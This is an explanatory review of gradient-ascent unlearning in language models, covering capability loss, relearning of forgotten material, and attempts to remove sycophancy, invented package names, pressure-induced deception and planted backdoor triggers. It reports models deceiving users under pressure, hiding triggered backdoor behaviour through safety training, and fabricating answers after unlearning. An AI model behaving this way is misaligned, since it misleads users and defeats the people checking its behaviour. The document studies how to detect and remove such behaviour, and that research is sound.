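General text may be enough to protect broad abilities. *RA²* (2026) cut a retain set from 500 passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to 25, and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. The MMLU score was 56.6% with 500 passages and 56.0% with 25, with no steady decline in between. The experiment used the paper's own unlearning method, so the result may not apply to gradient ascent.

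General text gives less protection to knowledge close to the forget set. *Opt-Out* (2024) argues that it may not teach a model to separate facts about one person from related facts, and uses the Wikipedia pages of ten connected people instead. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares retain-set examples that resemble the forget set with examples that are typical of the retain set. The typical examples can preserve broad usefulness, but they don't necessarily help the model distinguish what to forget from what to keep.

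Neighbours can be direct or indirect. If the model has to forget a historian born in Florence, facts about Florence are direct neighbours and facts about other historians are indirect ones. Bushipaka and colleagues tested both kinds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 little-known people. With joint ascent-descent, the model forgot less when it was given only indirect neighbours than when it was given only direct ones, and they recommend using both. They also criticise including only pages that link to each other. This would leave Florence unprotected, because the historian's page links to the page on Florence but that page doesn't link back.

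Some ways of sampling examples leave much of a good retain set unused. Many experiments pair each forget example with one retain example. Bushipaka and colleagues had 98 forget examples and 1,801 retain examples, so four passes with this pairing could use at most 392 of the retain examples, or 22%. They found that this pairing performed poorly. Cycling through the whole retain set uses every retain example, but it repeats each forget example about 18 times per pass, which adds much more ascent. Their preferred method still repeats the forget examples, but pairs those about each person with retain examples related to that person.

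### The repair can bring forgotten material back

A small step of retain training changes the forget loss by approximately

$$L_F(\theta - \eta g_R) - L_F(\theta) \approx -\eta \langle g_F, g_R \rangle.$$

Descent on retained text changes the loss on the forgotten text by the same formula as the damage from ascent, with the sign reversed. If the gradients on the two sets of text point in similar directions, training on the retained text makes the forgotten text more likely again.

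Some of this recovery is desirable, because ascent raises the forget loss partly by damaging the model's grammar and general knowledge, and restoring those abilities should lower it again. But the same training can also revive the specific facts or passages the model was supposed to lose. Both effects lower the forget loss, so the loss alone can't distinguish them.

A fairer test is to give the same additional training to a model retrained without the forgotten data, and check whether the unlearned model recovers more. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes earlier work on image models that made this comparison. Training on the retain set alone restored accuracy on the forgotten images for most unlearning methods, but not for the retrained model. Since the retain set contained none of the forgotten images, the unlearned models must still have held some information about them.

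Language models behave similarly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that training on harmless data can restore forgotten answers, even when the data resembles the forgotten text only in sentence structure. In *BLUR* (2025), even placeholder text in mock Latin could partly reverse unlearning, but the effect was stronger when the new text had more in common with the data used for unlearning. For a model that had unlearned hazardous biology knowledge, one of the harmless texts covered college biology, much like the retain set for that task.

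Retain examples close to the forget set protect neighbouring knowledge best, but they are also the most likely to revive what the model has forgotten. This risk is greater in descent-after-ascent than in the joint method, because no ascent term opposes the revival during the repair.

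## How much general capability do these methods cost in practice?

The measured loss of general capability ranges from almost none to nearly total, depending mainly on how far the training runs and which abilities the researchers test. In the most direct comparison, a short, carefully tuned run of gradient ascent left a language model's average test score almost unchanged. Longer runs and repeated removal requests did much more damage, and some of the losses barely changed the usual average scores.

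### Papers, code and books

Yao and colleagues made this comparison on Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model with openly available weights. To unlearn part of a model's original training data, they needed to know what was in it. They asked the companies behind several open models for a sample, and only Yi's developers sent one.

They drew three forget sets from that sample: 500 scientific papers from arXiv, 2,000 code files from GitHub and 100 books. The books were the largest set, at about 12 million tokens. The unseen text that stood in for retraining was about 6,000 newer papers, 16,000 code files and 50 books. They then adjusted each method's learning rate until perplexity on the forget set was close to this target, so they could compare the methods at roughly equal levels of forgetting.

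To reach the targets, loss had to rise by about 0.35 per token for code and 0.28 for books, but only 0.01 for papers. The model already predicted new papers almost as well as the ones it had trained on, so papers are a weak test of any method. For code and books, the newer text may be harder to predict simply because it is newer, which would make those targets too high.

The table shows the average score on four tests: MMLU, HumanEval, the harder ARC science questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last two columns give separate scores after unlearning code. "Similar text" means retained text of the same kind as the forget set, and "general text" means a broad sample of the training data.

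| Method | Average, papers | Average, code | Average, books | MMLU, code | HumanEval, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.48 | 45.48 | 45.48 | 63.37 | 16.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 45.53 | 45.40 | 44.91 | 63.45 | 14.63 |
| Random labels | 44.50 | 42.48 | 44.29 | 62.45 | 10.98 |
| Joint ascent-descent, similar text | 45.21 | 40.63 | 44.57 | 62.31 | 2.44 |
| Joint ascent-descent, general text | 44.91 | 44.73 | 45.10 | 63.15 | 14.63 |
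| Ascent with KL penalty, similar text | 45.28 | 45.30 | 45.59 | 63.40 | 14.63 |

Plain ascent changed the average by less than 0.6 points in all three cases, whereas on TOFU it reduced utility to zero. So ascent can avoid collapse, even with a large forget set. But the researchers settled on only four optimisation steps, each using a large share of the forget set, because more steps made training less stable and fewer seemed to average away detail. They also had a target for deciding when the model had forgotten enough.

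Ascent may have reduced general capability so little partly because the model forgot less than its perplexity suggests. On code, ascent raised perplexity from 2.40 to 3.53, slightly past the target of 3.42. But the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly fell only from 80.7% to 78.2%, an uneven pattern that ascent tends to produce. On unseen code, the share was 72.9%.

Random-label training did worse on both forgetting and general capability. On the code task, it lowered general capability by three points, yet perplexity on the forget set reached only 3.12. Training on the most probable wrong token lowered capability by about as much, to an average of 42.71, but brought perplexity much closer to the target. When random labels were used on the books task, most of the loss was in mathematics, where the score fell from 33.59 to 29.64.

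### A lost skill behind a small drop in MMLU

When Yao and colleagues combined ascent on code with ordinary training on similar code, the HumanEval score fell from 16.46% to 2.44%, or from 27 of the 164 programming problems solved to four. MMLU fell by only about one point, and perplexity on general retained text rose only from 9.24 to 9.38, so checking just those two figures would have missed the loss of programming ability.

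Even the four-test average understates the loss. It fell by 4.85 points, and 3.5 of those came from HumanEval, because the model lost nearly all of its ability to write code. A slight decline on all four tests could have lowered the average by the same amount.

This loss was also not part of the intended forgetting. The 2,000 files were a tiny part of the code in the training data, so a model retrained without them could still program. The smaller differences in HumanEval scores mean much less, since the model still solved 24 problems after ascent alone.

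The same combination didn't harm coding when the forget set consisted of books; the model then solved 29 problems. When the forget set was code but the descent used general text instead of similar code, it solved 24. The severe loss therefore appeared only when ascent and descent both used code. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that the two sets of updates work against each other when the texts are alike. Reaching the target would then require a higher learning rate, and the larger opposing updates could disrupt the coding ability that both sets of files depend on.

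This result fits poorly with the researchers' main recommendation, joint ascent-descent on similar text, which they describe as the most robust of their methods to changes in settings. Their evidence comes from the same code task, where they tried learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and runs of 1 to 32 steps. At the higher settings, perplexity on both the forget set and general text rose steeply under the other methods, on a chart whose axis extends to $10^{36}$, but stayed comparatively stable under the joint method.

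Both findings can be true, because a stable method can still reduce general capability. The joint method is less likely to ruin a model if someone picks a poor learning rate, but at the settings chosen for the main comparison it had the lowest average code score of all seven methods. Someone with a good target and time to tune would have done better with plain ascent or a KL penalty.

### How much depends on the settings

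*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* later tested the same model and found a much larger loss of capability from a similar method. It used papers and code from the Yi-6B study and compared methods at the same learning rates, instead of tuning each one to a target. For ascent with a KL penalty, doubling the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$ increased the loss of accuracy on retained text from 7.0 to 12.8 percentage points. The paper's text puts the loss after a single request at only 2–5%, which doesn't match its own figures for this method.

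Random labels appeared to do far less damage here, with losses of 0.8 to 3.4 points on retained text. But accuracy on the forget set fell by only 1.2 to 4.6 points, compared with 7.9 to 12.7 for ascent with the penalty. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on random labels. A method can appear to preserve capability because it has unlearned little, and a ranking at equal learning rates partly reflects how quickly each method acts.

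*NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Lai and Chen, 2025) is a competition entry in which tuning went badly. Lai and Chen tried to make a one-billion-parameter model forget invented stories, invented personal details and real documents from its training data. They trained for up to 500 steps, weighting ascent at 0.2 and the KL penalty at 1, and reported that retention was more fragile than forgetting.

The final model scored 22.9% on MMLU, slightly below random guessing and well under the organisers' minimum of 37.1%. The size of the drop is unknown, because Lai and Chen don't give the model's score before unlearning and models of this size often do little better than chance on MMLU. The competition's combined measure of forgetting and retention was zero, which is clearer evidence of a problem. That measure is a harmonic mean of 12 scores, so at least one must have been zero or close to it.

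The entry still finished 15th out of 24. The final score averaged three numbers, and the model did well on the third, scoring 0.824 on a test of whether an outsider could tell which texts had been in its training data. Lai and Chen present this as a clear success. But a badly damaged model can also score well on this test, because it predicts all text poorly and its predictions therefore reveal little about which texts it was trained on.

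### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

A company that offered unlearning as a service would have to handle more than one request. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that European data protection law would make it hard to batch them. If two people ask for deletion 31 days apart and the company has 30 days to respond to each, it must process the first request before it receives the second.

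Their benchmark tests six properties of an unlearned model. For the people whose data it contains, the model should not recite the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. For the company, the model should stay useful, and unlearning should work for large forget sets and successive requests. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on seven-billion-parameter models, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods removed at least some of the material but often made the models less useful, and none handled large or repeated removals well. The researchers concluded that the methods were not ready for real use.

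*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows the benchmark's results for forget sets of up to 3.3 million tokens and for up to four requests in a row. Utility dropped sharply for the ascent-based methods, gradient ascent and NPO, as the forget set grew. After repeated requests it was close to zero, even for the versions with a retain term.

The size of the forget set alone can't explain this, since ascent on 12 million tokens of books had little effect on Yi-6B's test scores. But a larger forget set usually means more ascent steps, and the Yi-6B run took only four. The two studies also measure different things. MUSE measures utility by the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions about retained news or the Harry Potter world, which reflects nearby knowledge more than general capability.

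Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, tracked the damage across successive unlearning requests. They made a small model, Phi-1.5, forget 20 of TOFU's fictional authors in five groups of four. The table shows the results for joint ascent-descent. The middle column shows how closely the model's answers about the latest four authors matched the true ones. The researchers considered a score of about 0.35 low enough to count as forgotten.

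| Requests completed | Overlap with forgotten answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.477 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.443 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.081 |

The method removed too little at first and far too much by the end, even though the researchers halved the learning rate after every request. Replacing ordinary retain training with a KL penalty raised utility after the fifth request to 0.206, which was still a loss of more than half.

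Some of this happens because each request does a little more harm. Wuerkaixi and colleagues argue that earlier requests also make later ones more harmful. In an experiment with NPO and a retain term, unlearning the first groups of authors had already made the answers about later groups much less likely. The model had therefore partly forgotten the later text before the request to unlearn it, which left that text more exposed to ascent.

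They prove a version of this for plain ascent on a two-class logistic model with two related forget sets. Suppose each set has $n$ examples, and let $X$ be the matrix of examples in the second set. If $\Delta\theta_{\text{after}}$ is the change in weights from $T$ steps on the second set after unlearning the first, and $\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}}$ is the change from unlearning the second set by itself, then

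$$\lVert X\,\Delta\theta_{\text{after}} \rVert > \lVert X\,\Delta\theta_{\text{alone}} \rVert + TC\sqrt{n},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data. The earlier request makes the later one change the model more, and the minimum extra change grows with the number of steps. The proof requires each example to resemble its counterpart in the other set much more than it resembles the rest, which real text won't satisfy exactly.

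An experiment with mixed requests supports the same conclusion. Utility fell less when the model unlearned news and then Harry Potter text than when it unlearned one Harry Potter book after another. Removing everything at once also reduced utility much less than removing it in stages, at the same level of forgetting.

This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that unlearning passages in smaller groups reduced the damage. The two studies used different data and different criteria for when a model had forgotten enough, and neither shows which approach is better in general. When requests arrive months apart, a company has to handle them separately anyway.

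Random labels may not solve the problem either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tested Yi-6B with up to 100 unlearning requests. At moderate settings, both ascent and random-label training sharply reduced performance on the forget and retain sets. A bounded loss limits how much any one text can change the model, but the changes from many requests can still add up.

### Fluency

Many common tests are multiple choice, and a model may still do reasonably well on them when it can no longer write. Dong and colleagues compared these two abilities after plain ascent on GPT-Neo, a small model with 125 million parameters. The forget set came from 15,000 passages that models of this family had memorised.

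The model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 32 tokens. MAUVE measures how closely these continuations resemble human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The repetition score reflects how much of the text consists of repeated three-token sequences.

| Strength of ascent | Average of six question-answering tests | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.503 | 0.718 | 0.035 | 17.2 |
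| 1 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.053 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 0.489 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 3.4 |

The middle setting cut the model's tendency to reproduce the memorised passages by only about half. The average score on the six tests fell by less than 3%, but MAUVE fell by more than 80%. At the strongest setting, the model's output was almost entirely repetition.

The perplexity column is misleading on its own. Perplexity fell as the writing got worse, because repeated words are easy to predict, whereas lower perplexity normally indicates more fluent text. This problem doesn't affect perplexity measured on real retained text, because the model doesn't generate that text.

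GPT-Neo is tiny by current standards, and the six tests were already hard for it before ascent, so its average had little room to fall. The results for Yao and colleagues' much larger model suggest that ascent can do less damage, and two of their four tests required the model to write out its answers. But the tests didn't measure the quality of ordinary prose, so the nearly flat average doesn't rule out a loss of fluency.

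### Nearby and general knowledge

Tests limited to the retain set's subject can miss general damage. Wuerkaixi and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to a model's weights, a crude way to weaken all its abilities slightly. At a noise level of 2%, the score on retained Harry Potter questions stayed the same and the score on TOFU hardly moved. Only the team's own test declined noticeably, from 0.764 to 0.732. That test covers many subjects and asks the model to complete sentences it had previously generated with high confidence.

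Joint ascent-descent, applied to requests to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, lowered the model's score on related questions from 0.694 to 0.117 and its score on the broader test from 0.764 to 0.198. The retain set, which consisted of text about the Harry Potter world, did not prevent either drop.

Multiple-choice scores can also hide a loss of general knowledge. Gu and colleagues examined a version of the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr that had unlearned hazardous biology through joint ascent-descent. Its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 42.6%, which is still well above the 25% expected from guessing and might suggest that about half of the tested knowledge had survived.

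When the model had to answer world-knowledge questions in its own words, the number of correct answers fell from 1,591 to 53. Its score for following instructions fell from 99% to zero. NPO and two other variants of ascent also ended with exactly 53 correct answers, so even those 53 may reflect the scoring method rather than remaining knowledge.

The same kind of unlearning did less complete damage to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 46.2% and its number of correct answers fell from 1,720 to 505, but it still followed instructions 89.8% of the time. Unlike the other model, it could still take part in a conversation, although both had lost similar amounts on MMLU.

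Gu and colleagues downloaded the unlearned Zephyr models from a public repository and did not tune them, so a gentler unlearning run might have done better. But people who download such models would get the same result.

### Honesty about what is gone

Gu and colleagues were mainly interested in whether an unlearned model is honest about the limits of its knowledge. They call a model honest if it still gives the answers it has retained and responds to questions about the forgotten subject by stating that it can't answer, even when asked again. They count it as dishonest if it invents a replacement fact, or if it refuses once and then answers after a mild follow-up. The word "lie" in the paper's title therefore has a broader meaning than in everyday use and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

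Joint ascent-descent did badly by this standard. The unlearned Llama model refused only 0.21% of questions about the forgotten subject, compared with 5.92% before unlearning. Ascent-based methods generally had low refusal rates, even when the prompt told the model to refuse if it wasn't sure. Raising the loss made the right answers unlikely, but the models became more confident in their output, with probabilities for the first token of an answer much more concentrated than the original model's.

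One example from Gu and colleagues is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it raised the risk of heart problems. A model trained with NPO answered a question about the drug with repeated tokens. That answer is useless, but a reader can see that something is wrong. A fluent, invented description of the drug is more dangerous, which is why they also object to the method that replaced Harry Potter facts with plausible alternatives.

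Their standard conflicts with the goal of matching a retrained model, since the retrained model that Yuan and colleagues trained on TOFU made up most of its answers about the authors left out of its training data. Either standard could be reasonable for someone's deleted records, but an honest refusal is clearly better than a convincing invention when the question is about medicine or safety. Neither gradient ascent nor random-label training teaches the model to refuse.

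### Could training on false answers cause wider misalignment?

Some forms of random-label training teach a model to give definite wrong answers, which could harm its behaviour more broadly as well as its capabilities. In fine-tuning experiments published in 2025, some models trained on narrow sets of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

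In those experiments, the researchers trained the models to produce bad output and had no forget set to remove, so they did not test unlearning. Their results show that training on false answers can have effects far from the subject of the training data, but not that random-label training causes misalignment.

The risk probably depends on the kind of replacement. Uniformly random tokens don't form answers, so they have little in common with the data in those experiments. Fluent but false medical or safety advice would be much closer. The reason for the bad output also seems to matter, since training on insecure code had much less effect when the prompts asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A forget set with wrong answers normally includes no such explanation.

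None of the capability tests described above would detect the problem, because a model can score well on MMLU and HumanEval and still give malicious advice. A direct test would be to train three copies of a model to unlearn the same facts, one with random tokens, one with fluent false answers and one with honest refusals, and then ask each copy open-ended questions on other subjects. If only the copy trained on false answers became more harmful, the choice of replacement answers would be the likely cause.

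## Can they remove a behaviour rather than a set of facts?

Gradient ascent can make an unwanted behaviour rare, even on prompts outside the forget set. But in an early and influential experiment, models that stopped giving harmful answers mostly produced blank space or gibberish instead. Later studies got more usable results by suppressing only a few tokens, or by also training the model on better answers.

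### What changes when the target is a tendency

The forget set for a behaviour is only a sample, since nobody can list every insult or lie a model might produce. Yao, Xu and Liu, whose 2023 study was among the first to unlearn behaviour in LLMs, suggest collecting examples from user reports and from testers who try to provoke bad answers. The examples don't have to come from the model's training data or its own outputs.

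When the forget set contains only a sample of the harmful answers, the forget loss is a poor measure of success. Suppose a user asks how to hurt people, and the most likely first words of the model's answer are "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". If the forget set contains only the answer that starts with "Gun", ascent moves most of the lost probability to the next most likely word, which may be "Poison". The loss on the "Gun" answer rises, but the model still gives a harmful answer.

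Something like this may have happened when Yao, Xu and Liu ran plain ascent on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still insulted users. The insults stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model answered the same prompts with blank space. They therefore recommend continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss becomes abnormally high, whereas the usual advice is to stop ascent early.

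An insult uses the same grammar as a compliment, so ascent on the whole answer also trains against ordinary language skill. Without a retrained model to compare with, researchers have to choose their own standard of success. Yao, Xu and Liu chose a low one because they had no examples of good answers. They counted any harmless output as a success, including random characters.

### Ascent, mismatched answers and a penalty

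Each training step in their method combines three gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon_1 g_F - \epsilon_2 g_M - \epsilon_3 g_K.$$

Here $g_F$ comes from the harmful answers, $g_M$ from the mismatched answers (harmless replies to unrelated questions) and $g_K$ from the KL penalty on normal prompts. The constants $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ weight the three terms.

The run of 1,000 batches also ruined the model's answers to normal questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, the model repeated "### Answer:". Ordinary training on normal data did not prevent this well enough, and the KL penalty worked best. The normal data also had to be in the same format as the harmful data. If the harmful examples were questions and the normal ones were passages from books, the model could learn to write nonsense after every question.

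The researchers tested the method on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. The forget set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with harmful and harmless answers. The normal questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Each model then answered 200 harmful prompts that were not in the forget set. The table shows the percentage of answers that a separate moderation model classified as harmful.

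| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on books | Ascent and penalty | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53 | 34.5 | 3 | 7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5 | 52.5 | 1 | 3 |

The effect spread beyond the forget set. But in four of the six unlearned models, a single repeated character made up more than 80% of the text in the responses to these prompts. A moderation model shouldn't flag blank space as harmful, so a low rate of harmful output doesn't show that the unlearned model can discuss a sensitive subject safely.

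The evidence on general capability is thin. The study measured the quality of answers to TruthfulQA questions and their similarity to the original model's answers, but it didn't test reasoning, mathematics or coding. On Llama 2, adding the mismatched answers moved the two scores in opposite directions. Quality rose almost to the original model's level (−3.44 compared with −3.34), but similarity fell from −0.69 to −1.32. For comparison, two sets of answers from the original model had a similarity score of −0.42.

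Yao, Xu and Liu also used the method to reduce false answers. Their forget set contained wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions. They counted an answer as false if it resembled the known wrong answer clearly more than the right one. On new misleading questions, the rate of false answers fell from 46–60% to 9–13%, but the output was again mostly one repeated character. The researchers explain that the model only has to recognise which type of question not to answer, so this result doesn't mean it became better at telling true from false.

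Ascent on harmful answers can be unstable on newer models too. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reports that, in tests on Llama 3 8B, two ascent-based methods needed carefully tuned gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, to stop the gradients from exploding.

### Comparison with preference training

The usual way to make a model less harmful is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. Yao, Xu and Liu compared this with unlearning on OPT-1.3B and found that both forms of unlearning took about 2% as much computing time as the full RLHF process.

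| Method | Harmful answers to new prompts | Distinct tokens in those answers | Quality on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53% | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 38% | 0.81 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | −3.21 |
| Ascent and penalty | 3% | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| All three terms | 7% | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| Ascent, penalty and a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 | −3.26 |

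The researchers conclude that unlearning can achieve better alignment than RLHF with a small fraction of the computation. That is true only if a blank answer counts as aligned. Ascent with the penalty tied with the fixed refusal for the lowest harmful rate, but its output was highly repetitive. The full three-term method did about as well as RLHF, since the difference between 7% and 7.5% is one prompt out of 200. RLHF also ran with mostly default settings, so tuning might have improved its result.

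The last row shows the most useful result. The researchers trained the model to answer every harmful prompt with "I can't assist it" instead of an unrelated reply. This matched the lowest harmful rate and gave users a readable response. The researchers only had to write one sentence, so they avoided gibberish without needing a large collection of ideal answers. They warn that their approach might also make the model refuse normal requests.

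### Invented software packages

Ascent did much better when the unwanted behaviour was confined to a few tokens. Programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these invented names, and developers or coding agents may then install it.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to stop two DeepSeek-Coder models from inventing package names. They chose 20 programming prompts that led the original model to name at least one real package and one invented one. They then checked every name against a saved copy of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, and marked the tokens of the invented names for suppression, leaving the surrounding text out of the forget loss.

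They tested the models on 40 reworded prompts and measured the share of all recommended packages that didn't exist. A model can't lower this rate just by recommending fewer packages, whereas blank answers were enough to lower the harmful rate. The coding score averages results on HumanEval, a similar test called MBPP, and stricter versions of both.

| Method | Invented packages, 7B model | Coding, 7B model | Invented packages, 16B model | Coding, 16B model |
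|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.2% | 66.98 | 27.8% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 66.95 | 13.8% | 77.35 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.07 | 17.6% | 76.17 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.57 | 6.1% | 73.17 |

Plain ascent removed about two-thirds of the problem on the smaller model and half on the larger one, with almost no change in coding ability. It also beat NPO, the form of ascent that weakens as examples become unlikely. Targeting a small number of tokens and running only ten passes probably helped.

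Adaptive Unlearning, the researchers' own method, uses NPO on the invented names and ordinary training on the real ones. It also trains on the remaining tokens to keep the model's general behaviour stable. In an early version that left those tokens out, the model's coding ability deteriorated severely and some of its answers went on indefinitely. The method ran far longer than the ascent baseline, so ascent might have needed similar protection in a run of that length.

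The suppression didn't generalise well from a fixed set of prompts. During training, the model kept generating new answers and reworded any prompt that stopped producing invented package names. With six rewordings per prompt, 3.9% of recommended packages were invented, compared with more than 10% when the prompts stayed the same.

The researchers also tested each half of the method separately. On the smaller model, suppressing invented names alone left the rate at 12.4%, and reinforcing real ones alone left it at 12.1%. Doing both brought it down to 2.6%. This suggests that a model benefits from learning what to recommend as well as what to avoid. But the full method also used a learning rate five times as high and more training, which may account for some of the difference. On the larger model, suppression alone brought the rate down to 7.1%, but the coding score fell to 61.97.

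Few behaviours are as easy to check as inventing package names, because you can look each name up in the package index, and no such index exists for false claims or harmful suggestions. Even so, an attacker who registers an invented name before training starts could make the method reinforce it.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say, is harder to isolate because it can affect a whole answer. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) made each model produce its own forget set. They took 400 prompts in which a user describes their background and asks for an opinion, and added an instruction such as "You are a sycophant." They then removed the instruction and trained the model to avoid giving the same answers to the original prompts. They made a retain set in the same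 way with the opposite instruction, so the model also saw examples of better behaviour.

The answers often began with phrases like "You are absolutely right!", which had an outsized effect on the gradient. A model could make the whole answer unlikely by dropping the opening and still agree with the user in the rest. The researchers therefore gave the first 15 tokens at most a tenth of the normal weight. This lowered the average sycophancy score on Llama 3 8B only from 49.8 to 49.0, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the method.

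They compared their method with NPO and a close variant, but not with plain ascent. The scores below show how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated views. Random guessing would score 50% on the first two subjects and about 36% on philosophy, which was absent from the forget set.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen2.5 7B, after |
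|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 98.6% | 50.4% | 96.2% | 72.8% |
| Politics | 77.7% | 53.4% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Philosophy | 94.8% | 43.2% | 97.1% | 83.7% |

General capability barely changed. MMLU fell by about 0.2 points on both models, and scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose slightly. Llama's instruction-following score fell by 2.4 points, and Qwen's rose by 2.0.

The improvement was much smaller on a more natural test, in which users suggested answers to factual questions. After unlearning, the rate at which Llama adopted wrong suggestions fell from 41.0% to 38.7%, and Qwen's rate fell from 63.6% to 56.5%. Both models still accepted nearly all correct suggestions, so they had not simply learned to disagree. But the large drops in the first test seem to depend heavily on its format, in which users describe themselves before asking for an opinion.

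The training also changed behaviour that the forget set didn't target. A model trained to predict readers' preferences chose the unlearned Llama's short stories over the original's 88% of the time. Ling and colleagues regard this as a gain in creativity, but don't claim to have proved that less sycophancy caused it. The stories changed considerably while MMLU scores hardly changed, so stable scores on standard tests don't show that unlearning affected only its target.

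### Lies that depend on the context

A deceptive model may answer a question correctly except under pressure. For example, if it is instructed to please the user, it may agree with a mistaken guess about where Concorde was built. Training should remove this tendency while preserving the model's ability to give the right answer.

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) asked two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models the same questions with and without such pressure. They kept a question only if the model answered truthfully in the neutral setting and falsely under pressure. This produced 1,359 examples for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 2,760 for QwQ. They used 500 per model for training.

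They compared several ways to use these examples. NPO made the false answer less likely, while a second method trained the model to give its own neutral answer under pressure. Their own method, PACT, added to the model's reasoning a short statement that acknowledged the pressure and declined to follow it. PACT also trained the model on legitimate instructions, such as keeping a secret or playing a character. The main comparison doesn't include plain ascent.

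| Method | Deceptive answers, QwQ | Deceptive answers, R1 | Secrets kept out of 30, QwQ | Secrets kept out of 30, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.6% | 50.4% | 27 | 28 |
| NPO | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18 | 25 |
| Training on neutral answers | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2 | 2 |
| PACT | 1.0% | 2.5% | 28 | 25 |

NPO's results varied greatly between the two models. Even on QwQ, the low deception rate overstates its success, because many of the answers that reviewers judged not deceptive still flattered the user and left out only the false claim. A different setting worked better on QwQ but made R1 produce fluent, meaningless text under pressure. R1's GSM8K score still rose by one point, and its MMLU score fell by only 2.6 points.

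Training on neutral answers removed nearly all the deception, but it also taught the models to ignore instructions more often. QwQ followed 74.8% of harmless formatting and style instructions, down from 94.2%, and R1 followed 54.8%, down from 82.4%. The loss did not show up on GSM8K or MMLU, because their questions came without such instructions. PACT kept both models within about one point of their original instruction-following scores.

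The neutral-answer method also generalised better than NPO. When Tang and Khanna reworded the instruction to please the user or moved the pressure into the user's message, the neutral-answer method reduced the share of answers flagged as false from 23–75% to 3–10%, while NPO left it at 17–56%. However, ten training steps on deceptive answers brought most of the behaviour back, even after PACT.

### Removing a planted trigger

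A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label any picture with a small yellow square in the corner as an aeroplane. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) introduced a way to defend image classifiers against such attacks using gradient ascent.

Networks usually learn the planted rule faster than the real categories, and the method relies on this difference. Early in training, it applies ascent to any example whose loss falls below a chosen threshold. This holds clean examples near the threshold, but the loss on poisoned examples keeps falling because the network learns them faster. The method then isolates the roughly 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it combines ascent on these examples with ordinary training on the others, a form of joint ascent-descent. This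 small sample can be enough because all the poisoned images share the same trigger, so breaking its link to the wrong label in some images tends to break it in the rest.

Ascent is easier in this setting than it would be on a language model. The defender controls training from the start and can see which examples the network learns first. Someone who downloads a finished LLM has neither the training data nor that record. A poisoned image also has one wrong label, while a poisoned answer may be a long passage of ordinary text, so ascent on it can damage much more than the planted rule.

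A useful forget set is also hard to build without the trigger. A backdoored LLM may already behave well on every prompt that lacks the trigger, so lowering the probability of bad answers to those prompts may have little effect on the triggered behaviour. Tang and Khanna cite earlier work in which safety training taught a model to hide a triggered behaviour.

If the defender knows the trigger, a backdoor may be easier to remove than deception. The neutral-answer method failed on deception because it taught the models to ignore instructions that also had legitimate uses, whereas a model loses nothing by ignoring a meaningless trigger phrase. The defender could train the model on prompts containing the trigger, paired with the answers it gives when the phrase is absent.

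### Are negative examples enough?

Yao, Xu and Liu argue for unlearning from bad examples alone, mainly because they are cheap to collect: users report bad answers and testers can provoke more, while good answers often need human writers. Bad examples also let training lower the probability of harmful text directly, whereas preference training does this less directly, by learning which answers people prefer. They add that a single harmful answer can make a user lose trust, so a developer with little money should stop harmful answers before working on helpful ones.

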